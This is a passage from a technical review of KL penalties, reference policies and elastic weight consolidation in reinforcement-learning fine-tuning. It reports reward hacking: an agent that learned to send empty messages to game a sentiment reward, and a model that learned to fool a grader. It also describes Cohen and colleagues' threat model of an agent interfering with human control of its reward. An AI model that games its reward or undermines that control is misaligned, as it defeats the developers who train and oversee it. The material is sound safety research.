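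They also prove that no fixed β can always prevent the loss. If one strategy has a high enough reward compared with the rest, relative to β, the best policy under the penalty puts almost all its probability on that strategy. For the KL penalty, this follows from the formula for the optimum. For example, if the reference uses four strategies equally often, one of them gets at least 99% of the probability once its reward exceeds that of every other by 5.7β. This gap is 0.57 at β = 0.1 and about 0.006 at β = 0.001.

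The theorem treats each strategy as a single option with its own average reward, which is a debatable simplification. If every correct answer to a question earns one point, the exact optimum preserves the relative odds of any two correct answers, so it would keep every strategy that works. Huang and colleagues argue that real training departs from this because an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely, so the strategies compete. Their proof needs specific assumptions about the learning rate and the length of responses. The drops in accuracy in the penalised runs give stronger evidence that the usual kind of penalty can fail than the theorem does.

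### When the errors have heavy tails

A checked reward usually has a fixed range, such as zero to one, but a learned reward may have no upper limit, in which case a few enormous errors can matter more than many small ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The guarantees a KL penalty can provide depend on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, the probability of exceeding a threshold shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of the threshold. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

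The central proof constructs a policy that is almost identical to the reference and still earns a large reward. Take all the responses whose reward is above some threshold *t*, and let p(t) be their total probability under the reference. Raise that probability to c/t, for some constant *c*, and scale down everything else in proportion. Average reward rises by at least about *c*, because a share c/t of the responses now earns at least *t* each. The KL from the reference is roughly

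(c/t) · log[(c/t) / p(t)].

A higher threshold means that the policy changes fewer responses, which lowers the KL, but those responses were rarer to begin with, which raises it. The tail determines which effect wins. For *c* = 10, an increase of at least 10 in average reward has these costs:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | Power law, p(t) = 1/t³ | Exponential, p(t) = exp(−t) | Normal distribution |
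|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 500 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

Under the power law, the KL shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. This holds for any *c*, so there are policies with arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily small KL. With a light tail this is impossible, because a limited KL allows only a limited gain in reward. Adding 10 to a normally distributed reward can take less KL than the table's method does, but even shifting the whole distribution up by 10 standard deviations requires 50 nats.

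In the last row of the power-law column, the policy behaves like the reference 99.999% of the time and produces responses with extremely high scores the other 0.001%. If the true utility is light-tailed, a KL this small can barely change the average utility, so nearly all the extra reward must be error. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the policy is no more useful than it was before training.

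The formula for the optimal policy is also undefined when the reward is heavy-tailed, because it divides by a sum, Z, that is infinite for every β. The objective then has no optimum, however strong the penalty is.

The light-tailed case is much more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls toward zero. Under these conditions, a weaker penalty improves the result because part of any very high proxy score comes from real utility.

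Independence is a strong condition, and the conclusion can fail without it even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In one of their examples, utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a middling response with a large error, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot lift expected utility above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the selection favours the top of the middling range.)

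To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence found for 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

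These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, although sampling can easily miss an extreme tail and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. If reward models have light tails, the theorem for independent errors predicts no overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues observed plenty. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are not independent, since the features that inflate a score may also make a response worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

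The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training with a fixed β, in which case utility might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then gain reward only by using the same KL more effectively, for example by making rare errors more extreme.

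A bounded reward rules out the problem, but it can also remove the incentive to account for extreme outcomes. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, and a trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond some limit has no incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from even larger ones.

### When the reference is an imitation

Staying close to the reference would matter less if the reward were perfect or if the reference never did anything harmful. A language model is a less certain anchor than a harmless reference because it only approximates the people whose text it learned to predict. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a capable agent could exploit the difference between the model and those people.

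The argument starts with the triangle inequality, which holds for true distances but not for KL divergence. Under this inequality, the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Because KL doesn't obey it, a policy close to the imitation need not be close to the people being imitated, even when the imitation is close to them.

Suppose a trusted person never reveals a password, and a model trained to imitate that person reveals it with probability 1%. The KL of the person from the model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. Reinforcement learning could raise the probability of revealing the password to 50% while moving the policy about 1.6 nats from the model.

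Training a predictor minimises the KL in the direction that was 0.01 here. This training strongly discourages the model from assigning near-zero probability to things people do, but only weakly discourages it from assigning some probability to things they never do.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger dataset would not drive the 1% toward zero in unfamiliar situations, even for an ideal learner. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how the person behaves, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and averages their predictions. In their version, known as Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight.

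For any hypothesis about the person, there is a second one that agrees with it until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. If the addition takes Δ bits of code, the second hypothesis starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event, so the ratio of their weights is still 2^−Δ when it happens. Since this is true for every hypothesis, the imitator must then give at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to the possibility that the person will start pursuing the reward.

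An agent can act on that possibility. If a mixture gives weight *w* to some policy, that policy's KL from the mixture is at most ln(1/w) nats, however many actions it takes. If the switch takes Δ bits to describe, the policy that makes it has weight 2^−Δ, so the agent's total KL is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. For a 20-bit switch, that is less than 14 nats over an entire lifetime of actions.

Δ is small when the event and the reward are both simple to describe, though it also includes the length of a number that sets how much reward to aim for. A KL budget larger than Δ would allow the agent to wait for a simple, unprecedented event and then pursue nearly the maximum reward, including in ways the person would never have considered. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with settings where getting nearly the maximum reward means interfering with human control of the reward.

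More data helps surprisingly little. As the record of past behaviour grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event still to come takes more bits to describe. But that number of bits grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, so developers could hardly loosen the KL budget as data accumulated. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

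The proof applies to an idealised learner that no one can build, and it implies danger only if we assume that near-maximal reward is harmful. Real language models may rule out strange behaviour more firmly than Solomonoff induction does, or less consistently. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it is a reason for caution as real systems become more careful.

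Not every other measure would be an improvement on KL. The paper also considers total variation distance, which depends on how much probability moves, regardless of how unlikely the favoured action was before. Under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation of them. A KL limit at least rules out actions that were impossible under the reference.

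### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's reference. After each student reply, a separate small model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

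The researchers first tried the standard method, a fixed penalty on each token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. So they built a hard limit on the episode's total KL into the network. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

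The agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. When the teacher sent an empty message, the student replied with one too, which the rating model scored as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them from the conversation so far, so continuing used very little of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward. The agents with 10 nats could not make every message empty, but they used nearly all their budget moving in that direction.

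GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agents' teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 82.3%. More room to optimise therefore made the teaching worse, as in the overoptimisation experiments.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, an agent can routinely do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent moved more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model trained on it. However, nobody measured the agent's distance from human behaviour, and the estimate rests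 on their judgement of what the data contain.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator toward a simple behaviour with little KL divergence, but not the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple whatever the reward. The harm was mild, but no one could have told from a KL of 10 or 20 nats that the teacher had stopped teaching.

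### Why the total matters more than the average

Developers often report KL per token, which makes long and short responses comparable. This average is misleading for a behaviour that adds a lot of KL when it starts but little as it continues. A total of 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens but only 0.008 over 2,560, which looks like a much tighter anchor. However, the switch to silence adds about the same total KL in both cases, and the longer conversation has more time left after the switch.

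Cohen and colleagues checked this by lengthening the episodes while keeping the total KL budget fixed. This lowered the KL per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

*ARMOR* notes that developers training models on reasoning tasks often put the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward, to avoid penalising long responses. If the loss then averages the penalty over tokens, a single switch with a large penalty near the start of a long response has little effect on the average. This dilution would be greatest for agents that take thousands of actions in one episode. A budget for total KL has a different drawback, because it sets the same limit for long and short tasks even though a long task may legitimately call for more departures.

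### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible hypothesis about the person. Suppose the person can either reply or stay silent, and three plausible hypotheses put the probability of a reply at 90%, 80% and 95%. The lowest probabilities are 80% for replying and 5% for silence, so the imitator asks the person what to do the remaining 15% of the time.

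If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL from the person is then no larger than its KL from the imitator, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. This repairs the step that failed because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. An action that the person would never take has zero probability under the imitator, so no policy with a finite KL from the imitator can take it. The developer can make it as likely as desired that the true description stays among the plausible ones, but this requires a longer list of hypotheses and more questions.

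The paper sums up the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In the password example, the ordinary imitator assigns the act a 1% probability because it is uncertain, whereas the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero if any plausible hypothesis does, and asks for help instead.

Nobody has built such an imitator at the scale of a language model, because computing it exactly is intractable. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. The agent also needs a person available to answer its questions. These become rarer, in the sense that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, but the agent could still ask often for a long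 period early on.

Another objection is that the method limits how useful an AI can be. In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another pointed out that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level and have no plan for going much further. This limitation matters less if the aim is to preserve a few dispositions, but the imitator's caution applies to every action, including those the developer wants to improve.

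### Limiting the damage and repairing the reward

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between the average reward a reward model gives a policy and the policy's true average reward, for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution and equals 1 if they have not moved. A penalty can affect the coverage coefficient but not the reward model's error on its training distribution.

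The assistant in the previous section went from guessing 1% of the time to guessing half the time, a KL of 1.6 nats. If the reward model learned from the original assistant's answers to the same questions, the coverage coefficient is about 5, so a typical error of 0.1 in training could become an error of up to 0.5 in the new policy's average reward.

A KL penalty affects the coverage coefficient only indirectly, because a small KL does not imply a small coefficient. If a policy gives a certain response 1% of the time, and the reference would give it once in a trillion times, the KL can be only 0.22 nats. But the coefficient is about 10,000, which makes the bound useless. With rewards between 0 and 1, this response can change the average reward by at most 0.01. Without a limit on the reward, it could change the average by any amount, as in the heavy-tailed case.

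In practice the penalty may be even weaker against such responses, because trainers often clip extreme log-ratios to keep training stable. The response in this example has a log-ratio of 23, so clipping at 10 would remove more than half of it. Tang and colleagues show that the error from clipping does not disappear as the number of samples grows.

One way to reduce the reward model's own error is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of total distance *d* into *k* such rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k, assuming that each round follows the same curve and that the distances add up. They did not test this prediction.

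Another option is to allow for errors in the reward during training. Wang and colleagues assume the reward may be wrong within set limits and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. Their method's best score on a held-out gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms. A more familiar cautious method, which maximises the lowest reward possible within those limits, reached only 0.79.

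A strong KL penalty can keep the honest assistant admitting ignorance even while the reward model still scores guesses higher. The next developer who trains against that reward model with a much smaller β will get an assistant that guesses.

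## Fixed, reset and moving reference policies

A developer can loosen a KL penalty without changing β by replacing the reference policy partway through training. The calculations so far used a fixed reference, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Several recent methods for long training runs replace the reference every few hundred steps or continuously update it as a running average of the policy.

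### Why a fixed reference can stall training

With a fixed reference, training moves toward a fixed policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). Near that policy, the penalty cancels the reward's pull, so further training changes little. If β is large, progress slows while the policy still earns much less reward than it could.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), describes such a stall in practice. As training went on, the KL term could come to dominate the loss, and the policy updates shrank. This is a little surprising with a β of only 0.0001. At that strength, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^10,000 at the optimum, so the penalty's effect on the optimum can hardly have caused the stall. Spikes in the estimated KL may have caused it. NVIDIA used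 the k3 estimator, which includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. A sample 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference would therefore add about one point to the loss, even at this β.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can also stall long before it reaches its final policy. Each update strengthens a response more the more often the policy already gives it and the further its reward exceeds the average. A common, fairly good response can therefore gain faster than a rarer but better one and crowd it out, even while the average reward rises. In their constructed example, the initial model gives the best response with probability at least one in six. Training first makes that response exponentially rare and then takes exponentially many steps to recover it. The example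 uses exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

A KL penalty toward the initial model does not prevent this collapse. The policy can get close to the best reward only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become very rare. A strong penalty would keep the best response common enough to learn from, but it would also keep the policy far from the best reward.

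A fixed reference holds back training more with some methods than with others. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 8,000 updates with β at 0.01. Their method averaged 32.96% on five benchmarks with a fixed reference, and 46.58% when they replaced the reference every 160 updates. But the standard algorithm, GRPO, reached 42.64% with a fixed reference.

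### Resetting the reference

ProRL's remedy is a hard reset, which works as follows:

1. Copy the initial model to serve as the reference, and train the policy with a KL penalty toward it.
2. Check the policy regularly on a held-out validation set.
3. When the scores fall or stop improving, replace the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy, and clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.
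4. Resume training with the penalty now measured from the new reference, and repeat.

NVIDIA applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model over about 16,000 GPU hours. By the end of the first run, training was unstable and validation scores were falling. After a hard reset, scores improved again in a second run with the same settings. This is the clearest evidence in the report that resets help, although clearing the optimiser may have contributed as much as changing the reference. Later resets coincided with other changes, including new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, and twice as many sampled responses per prompt. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these gains came from the whole training recipe, not just the resets.

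Other researchers reset the reference policy on a schedule. Huang and colleagues show that this can work with a strong penalty because each round makes a small, easy improvement, and the improvements add up. If every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall in reward after *k* rounds is at most β/*k* times the logarithm of a number measuring how rarely the initial model gives a best response. If the initial model gives a best response in one in six tries and β is 0.5, 18 rounds are enough to come within 0.05 of the best possible reward.

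### What resets do to the original anchor

The accumulation that rescues the reward also weakens the original anchor. Zhang and Zhang and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both derive by how much. Let π₀ be the original policy, and suppose that each round converges. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one", the first two rounds give

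π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β).

Each further round multiplies by the same factor again, so after *k* rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/k)).

This is the optimum of a single round at strength β/*k*, so ten rounds at a given β anchor the policy to the original a tenth as strongly as one round does.

Take the assistant that admits ignorance 99% of the time, with a reward that favours guessing by 1 and β at 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of guessing by about 7.4:

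| Rounds completed | Share of guesses | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 nats | 3.20 nats |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 nats | 4.32 nats |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 nats | 4.56 nats |

With a fixed reference, guessing would have stayed at 7%. Five rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.5 end at the same policy as one round with a coefficient of 0.1. Within each round, the policy's KL from its current reference never exceeds about 0.42 nats, so the run would look well anchored to a developer who logs only that figure. Also logging the KL from the original model would reveal the drift, and requires only a saved copy of that model.

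Resets also lower the reward gap needed to overturn a disposition. Under a fixed reference, the gap has to exceed β times the log odds in the disposition's favour. After *k* rounds with resets, it only has to exceed a *k*th of that. Suppose the reward favours guessing by 0.1, perhaps because of a slight bias among raters. With a fixed reference and β at 0.5, guessing settles at 1.2%, however long training lasts. With resets, it becomes more likely than honesty in the 23rd round. Resets also help when a disposition ought to change, because a small but consistent reward for the right answer will eventually overturn it.

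In theory, a disposition that doesn't affect the reward survives any number of rounds, because the relative odds of equally rewarded responses never change. But real training only approximates each optimum, and a reset makes any accidental change part of the next reference. A fixed reference would keep penalizing that change. Zhang and Zhang's guarantee for the final reward has a related problem, because it multiplies the error in fitting each round by a factor that grows with the square of the number of rounds. The guarantee concerns reward rather than dispositions, but it shows that longer runs can depend more heavily on accurate training.

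### A reference that trails behind

A reference can also move continuously. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, an average in which older versions count for less and less. After each training step, the reference's weights become

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

where θ stands for the policy's weights and η is a number slightly below 1. At η = 0.99, the reference closes 1% of its distance to the policy at each step.

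Zhang and Ba analyse the distance between the two, which they call the lag. For small changes, the penalty acts like the spring described earlier. Consider one direction in the space of weights, and suppose that the reward pushes the policy in that direction by a constant amount *a* per step. Let *s* be the share of the lag that the penalty removes per step, which grows with β, the learning rate and the Fisher information. The reference's own movement removes another share, 1 − η. The lag therefore settles where these losses balance the push:

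lag = a / (1 − η + s).

A constant lag means that the policy and the reference are moving at the same speed. The reference covers a share 1 − η of the lag at each step, so the speed of both is

a · (1 − η) / (1 − η + s).

A moving reference limits how fast a disposition can drift but not how far it can eventually go. At η = 0.99 and s = 0.04, for example, the policy moves at a fifth of the speed it would have without a penalty, and it keeps moving for as long as the reward keeps pushing it that way. With a fixed reference (η = 1), the policy stops at a distance of *a*/*s* from the reference.

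This calculation assumes that the reward's push and the Fisher information hardly change over many steps. It also requires that *s* stay below 1 + η in every direction. Otherwise, the penalty overshoots by more at each step and training becomes unstable.

Zhang and Ba's method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. With the same method, a 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions using a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA. Both results also depend on a more precise way of computing the KL, so they do not show how much the averaged reference helped on its own.

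Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, uses an average of the policy's recent weights to undo some of its drift. The trainer periodically replaces the policy with this average, then restarts the average from the initial model. Resetting the reference, by comparison, leaves all of the drift in place.

### Why resets can improve the true reward

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do more than lower the effective β, which a developer could also do by choosing a smaller β at the start. On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, they compared GRPO with a fixed reference and GRPO with a reset every 200 steps, tuning β for each. They used a large "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model scored above human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from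 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 54.1% to 70.2% at 0.5 billion parameters but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% at 1.5 billion.

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no fixed β without resets did as well as resetting the reference. In theory, a run with resets at β = 0.3 has the same optimum after five rounds as a run without resets at β = 0.06. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and decreasing the penalty, using β in the first round, β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on. In theory this has the same optimum as resetting in every round. It did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

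The benefit must therefore come from the path that training takes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely lower the reward. They argue that sharp peaks in a proxy reward are often errors, because true quality should not differ much between very similar responses. In their runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and levelled off before the gradients shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round started from a region where the reward model was more reliable. A decreasing β doesn't hold the policy near that region, because the penalty still pulls it toward the original model.

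Rounds therefore need to continue well after the reward has stopped rising, so resets take a lot of compute. The theory behind the explanation also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models output discrete tokens. It doesn't rule out optima that are flat but wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues then aimed for flatness directly, with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient and no KL penalty at all. To estimate the effect of this gradient regularisation, they move the weights slightly along the gradient, compute the gradient again and compare the two. They tested it on general instructions, with GPT-4.1-Nano judging the trained models' answers against reference answers:

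| Share of answers preferred | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the plain penalty at two of the three sizes, so their advantage on summaries does not hold everywhere. Gradient regularisation did best at all three. It also helped when a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the grader, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

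Gradient regularisation protects against errors in the proxy reward, but it has no reference policy to anchor to, so nothing in its objective preserves a disposition that the reward does not measure.

### The hold on earlier abilities

*ARMOR*, which anchors the policy with responses sampled from a reference instead of a KL penalty, also compared reset schedules. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy in mathematics than never resetting it. All versions, including the one without resets, did better than training without an anchor.

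The choice of snapshot mattered too. The researchers started one run from the model's best checkpoint and another from a later checkpoint, taken after accuracy had fallen. Both runs improved, but the one from the better checkpoint reached a clearly higher peak. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on competition mathematics. A developer who selects snapshots this way could adopt a reference that is better at mathematics but less honest, and would then be anchoring the model to that less honest behavior.

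Scores on general tests are a limited check on what else a model has retained. When the researchers applied *ARMOR* to models trained with the DAPO recipe, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.3% to 42.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 56.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With another recipe, QAE, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.8% to 39.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to longer training, which allows more forgetting, and to a feature of QAE that can discard the anchor responses. An evolving anchor therefore does not necessarily erode general ability, but these tests do not measure honesty or refusal.

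The choice of reference also determines what a stronger penalty can undo. Suppose the assistant guesses 80% of the time after three rounds. If the developer restores the original reference and makes β very large, further training pulls that rate back toward 1%. If the reference is the latest snapshot, the same β holds the rate at 80%.

This is a reason to keep the original model as the reference, but in *ARMOR*, a KL penalty toward the base model made performance on mathematics deteriorate rapidly. The original model is the safer anchor for dispositions that were already good, but it also pulls the policy back toward its original weaknesses.

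### Keeping two references

A developer can combine a fixed reference with a moving one. He and colleagues, whose split penalty was described earlier, give a share α of the penalty to the initial model and the rest to the current policy. They prove that this is equivalent to a single penalty toward a blend of the two, which is proportional to

π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α)

where π_t is the current policy. At α = 1 the reference is fixed, and at α = 0 it moves completely with the policy.

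Their formula also implies a limit on the total drift if the reward stays the same and each round converges before the moving reference is updated. Each round, the blend cancels a share α of the accumulated drift in the log odds, while the reward adds a constant amount. The drift stops growing when these amounts are equal, which happens at the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty strength αβ.

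For the honest assistant with β and α both at 0.5, guessing rises to 7% after one round, 17% after two and 25% after three, and levels off at 36%. With resets alone, it would pass 99% by the fifth round. The limit rises as αβ falls, however. With α at 0.2 and β still at 0.5, guessing would level off at 99.6%, the same as with a fixed reference at β = 0.1.

In He and colleagues' helpfulness test, a judge model compared responses from standard PPO with those from a policy trained with both a fixed and a moving reference. It preferred the latter in 59% of comparisons, and in 60% when training kept PPO's clipping. A policy can therefore still improve with a fixed reference if it also has a moving one. The test measured only helpfulness, so it doesn't show how well the fixed reference protects an early disposition over a long training run.

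## Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) anchors a network's weights instead of its outputs, and holds a weight more firmly the more important it is to the old task. The old task could be the honest assistant's early training, and the new one whatever its developer fine-tunes it on next. EWC is ten years old, and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) still treats it as a standard method.

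### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty treats the reference policy as a prior over responses. EWC uses a prior over weights. Let A and B stand for the data of the old and new tasks, and θ for all the weights together. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a setting of the weights, given both datasets, satisfies

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

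Training on both tasks at once would maximise this sum over the weights. The first term is the negative of the loss on B, which the developer can compute without A's data. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. (*On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrects a harmless slip in the original paper, which writes this term as log p(B).) Everything the network learned from A is therefore in the middle term, the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. A developer who could store that distribution exactly could delete A's data and still find the weights that training on both tasks would find.

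Storing it exactly is impossible for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian. Huszár sets out the steps:

1. Training on A ended at weights θ*, where −log p(θ | A) is at a minimum. Its slope there is zero, so close to θ* it has the shape of a bowl, ½ Σ Hᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)(θⱼ − θⱼ*) plus a constant. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how steeply the bowl curves. A bowl-shaped negative log-probability is a Gaussian, here with its centre at θ* and H as its precision, the inverse of its variance.
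2. If the network predicts A's data almost perfectly, H is approximately N · F, where N is the number of examples and F is the Fisher information. (This ignores any prior over the weights before task A.)
3. For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 64 quintillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and treats the rest as zero. It therefore ignores the possibility that a change in one weight could offset a change in another.
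4. On a finite dataset, this kind of Gaussian tends to be too narrow. EWC replaces N with an adjustable number, λ, which gives the developer some control over this.

Reversing the signs turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, θᵢ* is its value at the end of task A, and Fᵢ is its Fisher value. λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

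van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, defines the Fisher value as

Fᵢ = average of [∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ]²

where the inputs x come from the old task and the outputs y come from the model itself, with its weights at θ*. If a small change in a weight barely alters the probability of any output, its Fisher value is close to zero. Because of the square, a weight with ten times the effect gets a hundred times the value.

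The EWC penalty has the same quadratic form as the KL divergence for small weight changes, apart from the discarded entries of F. It is therefore roughly a KL penalty on the old task's inputs, computed in advance, with λ corresponding to β.

### The procedure

In practice, a developer going from task A to task B does the following:

1. Train the network on A until the loss stops falling, and save a copy of the weights.
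2. Run inputs from A through the network. For each one, sample an output, compute how its log-probability responds to every weight, and square each of these derivatives.
3. Average the squares over the inputs to get one Fisher value per weight. A's data are no longer needed.
4. Choose λ, usually by trying several values.
5. Train on B with the penalty added to the loss. At every update, the penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value with a force of λ · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*).

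For each weight, the method stores its current value, its old value and its Fisher value. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of weights and examples. In step 2, many implementations use the correct answers from the training data instead of sampled outputs. Wiest and *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) both find that common versions give too little protection to what the model already does well.

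When outputs are sampled, step 2 requires inputs but not the original answers. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model still needs either the Fisher values themselves or inputs similar to those from the model's early training.

When a third task follows tasks A and B, Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep the penalty for A and add another centred on the weights learned for B. Huszár objects that this counts A's data twice, because the penalty for A already influenced the weights learned for B. He proposes a single penalty centred on the latest weights.

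### An example with two weights

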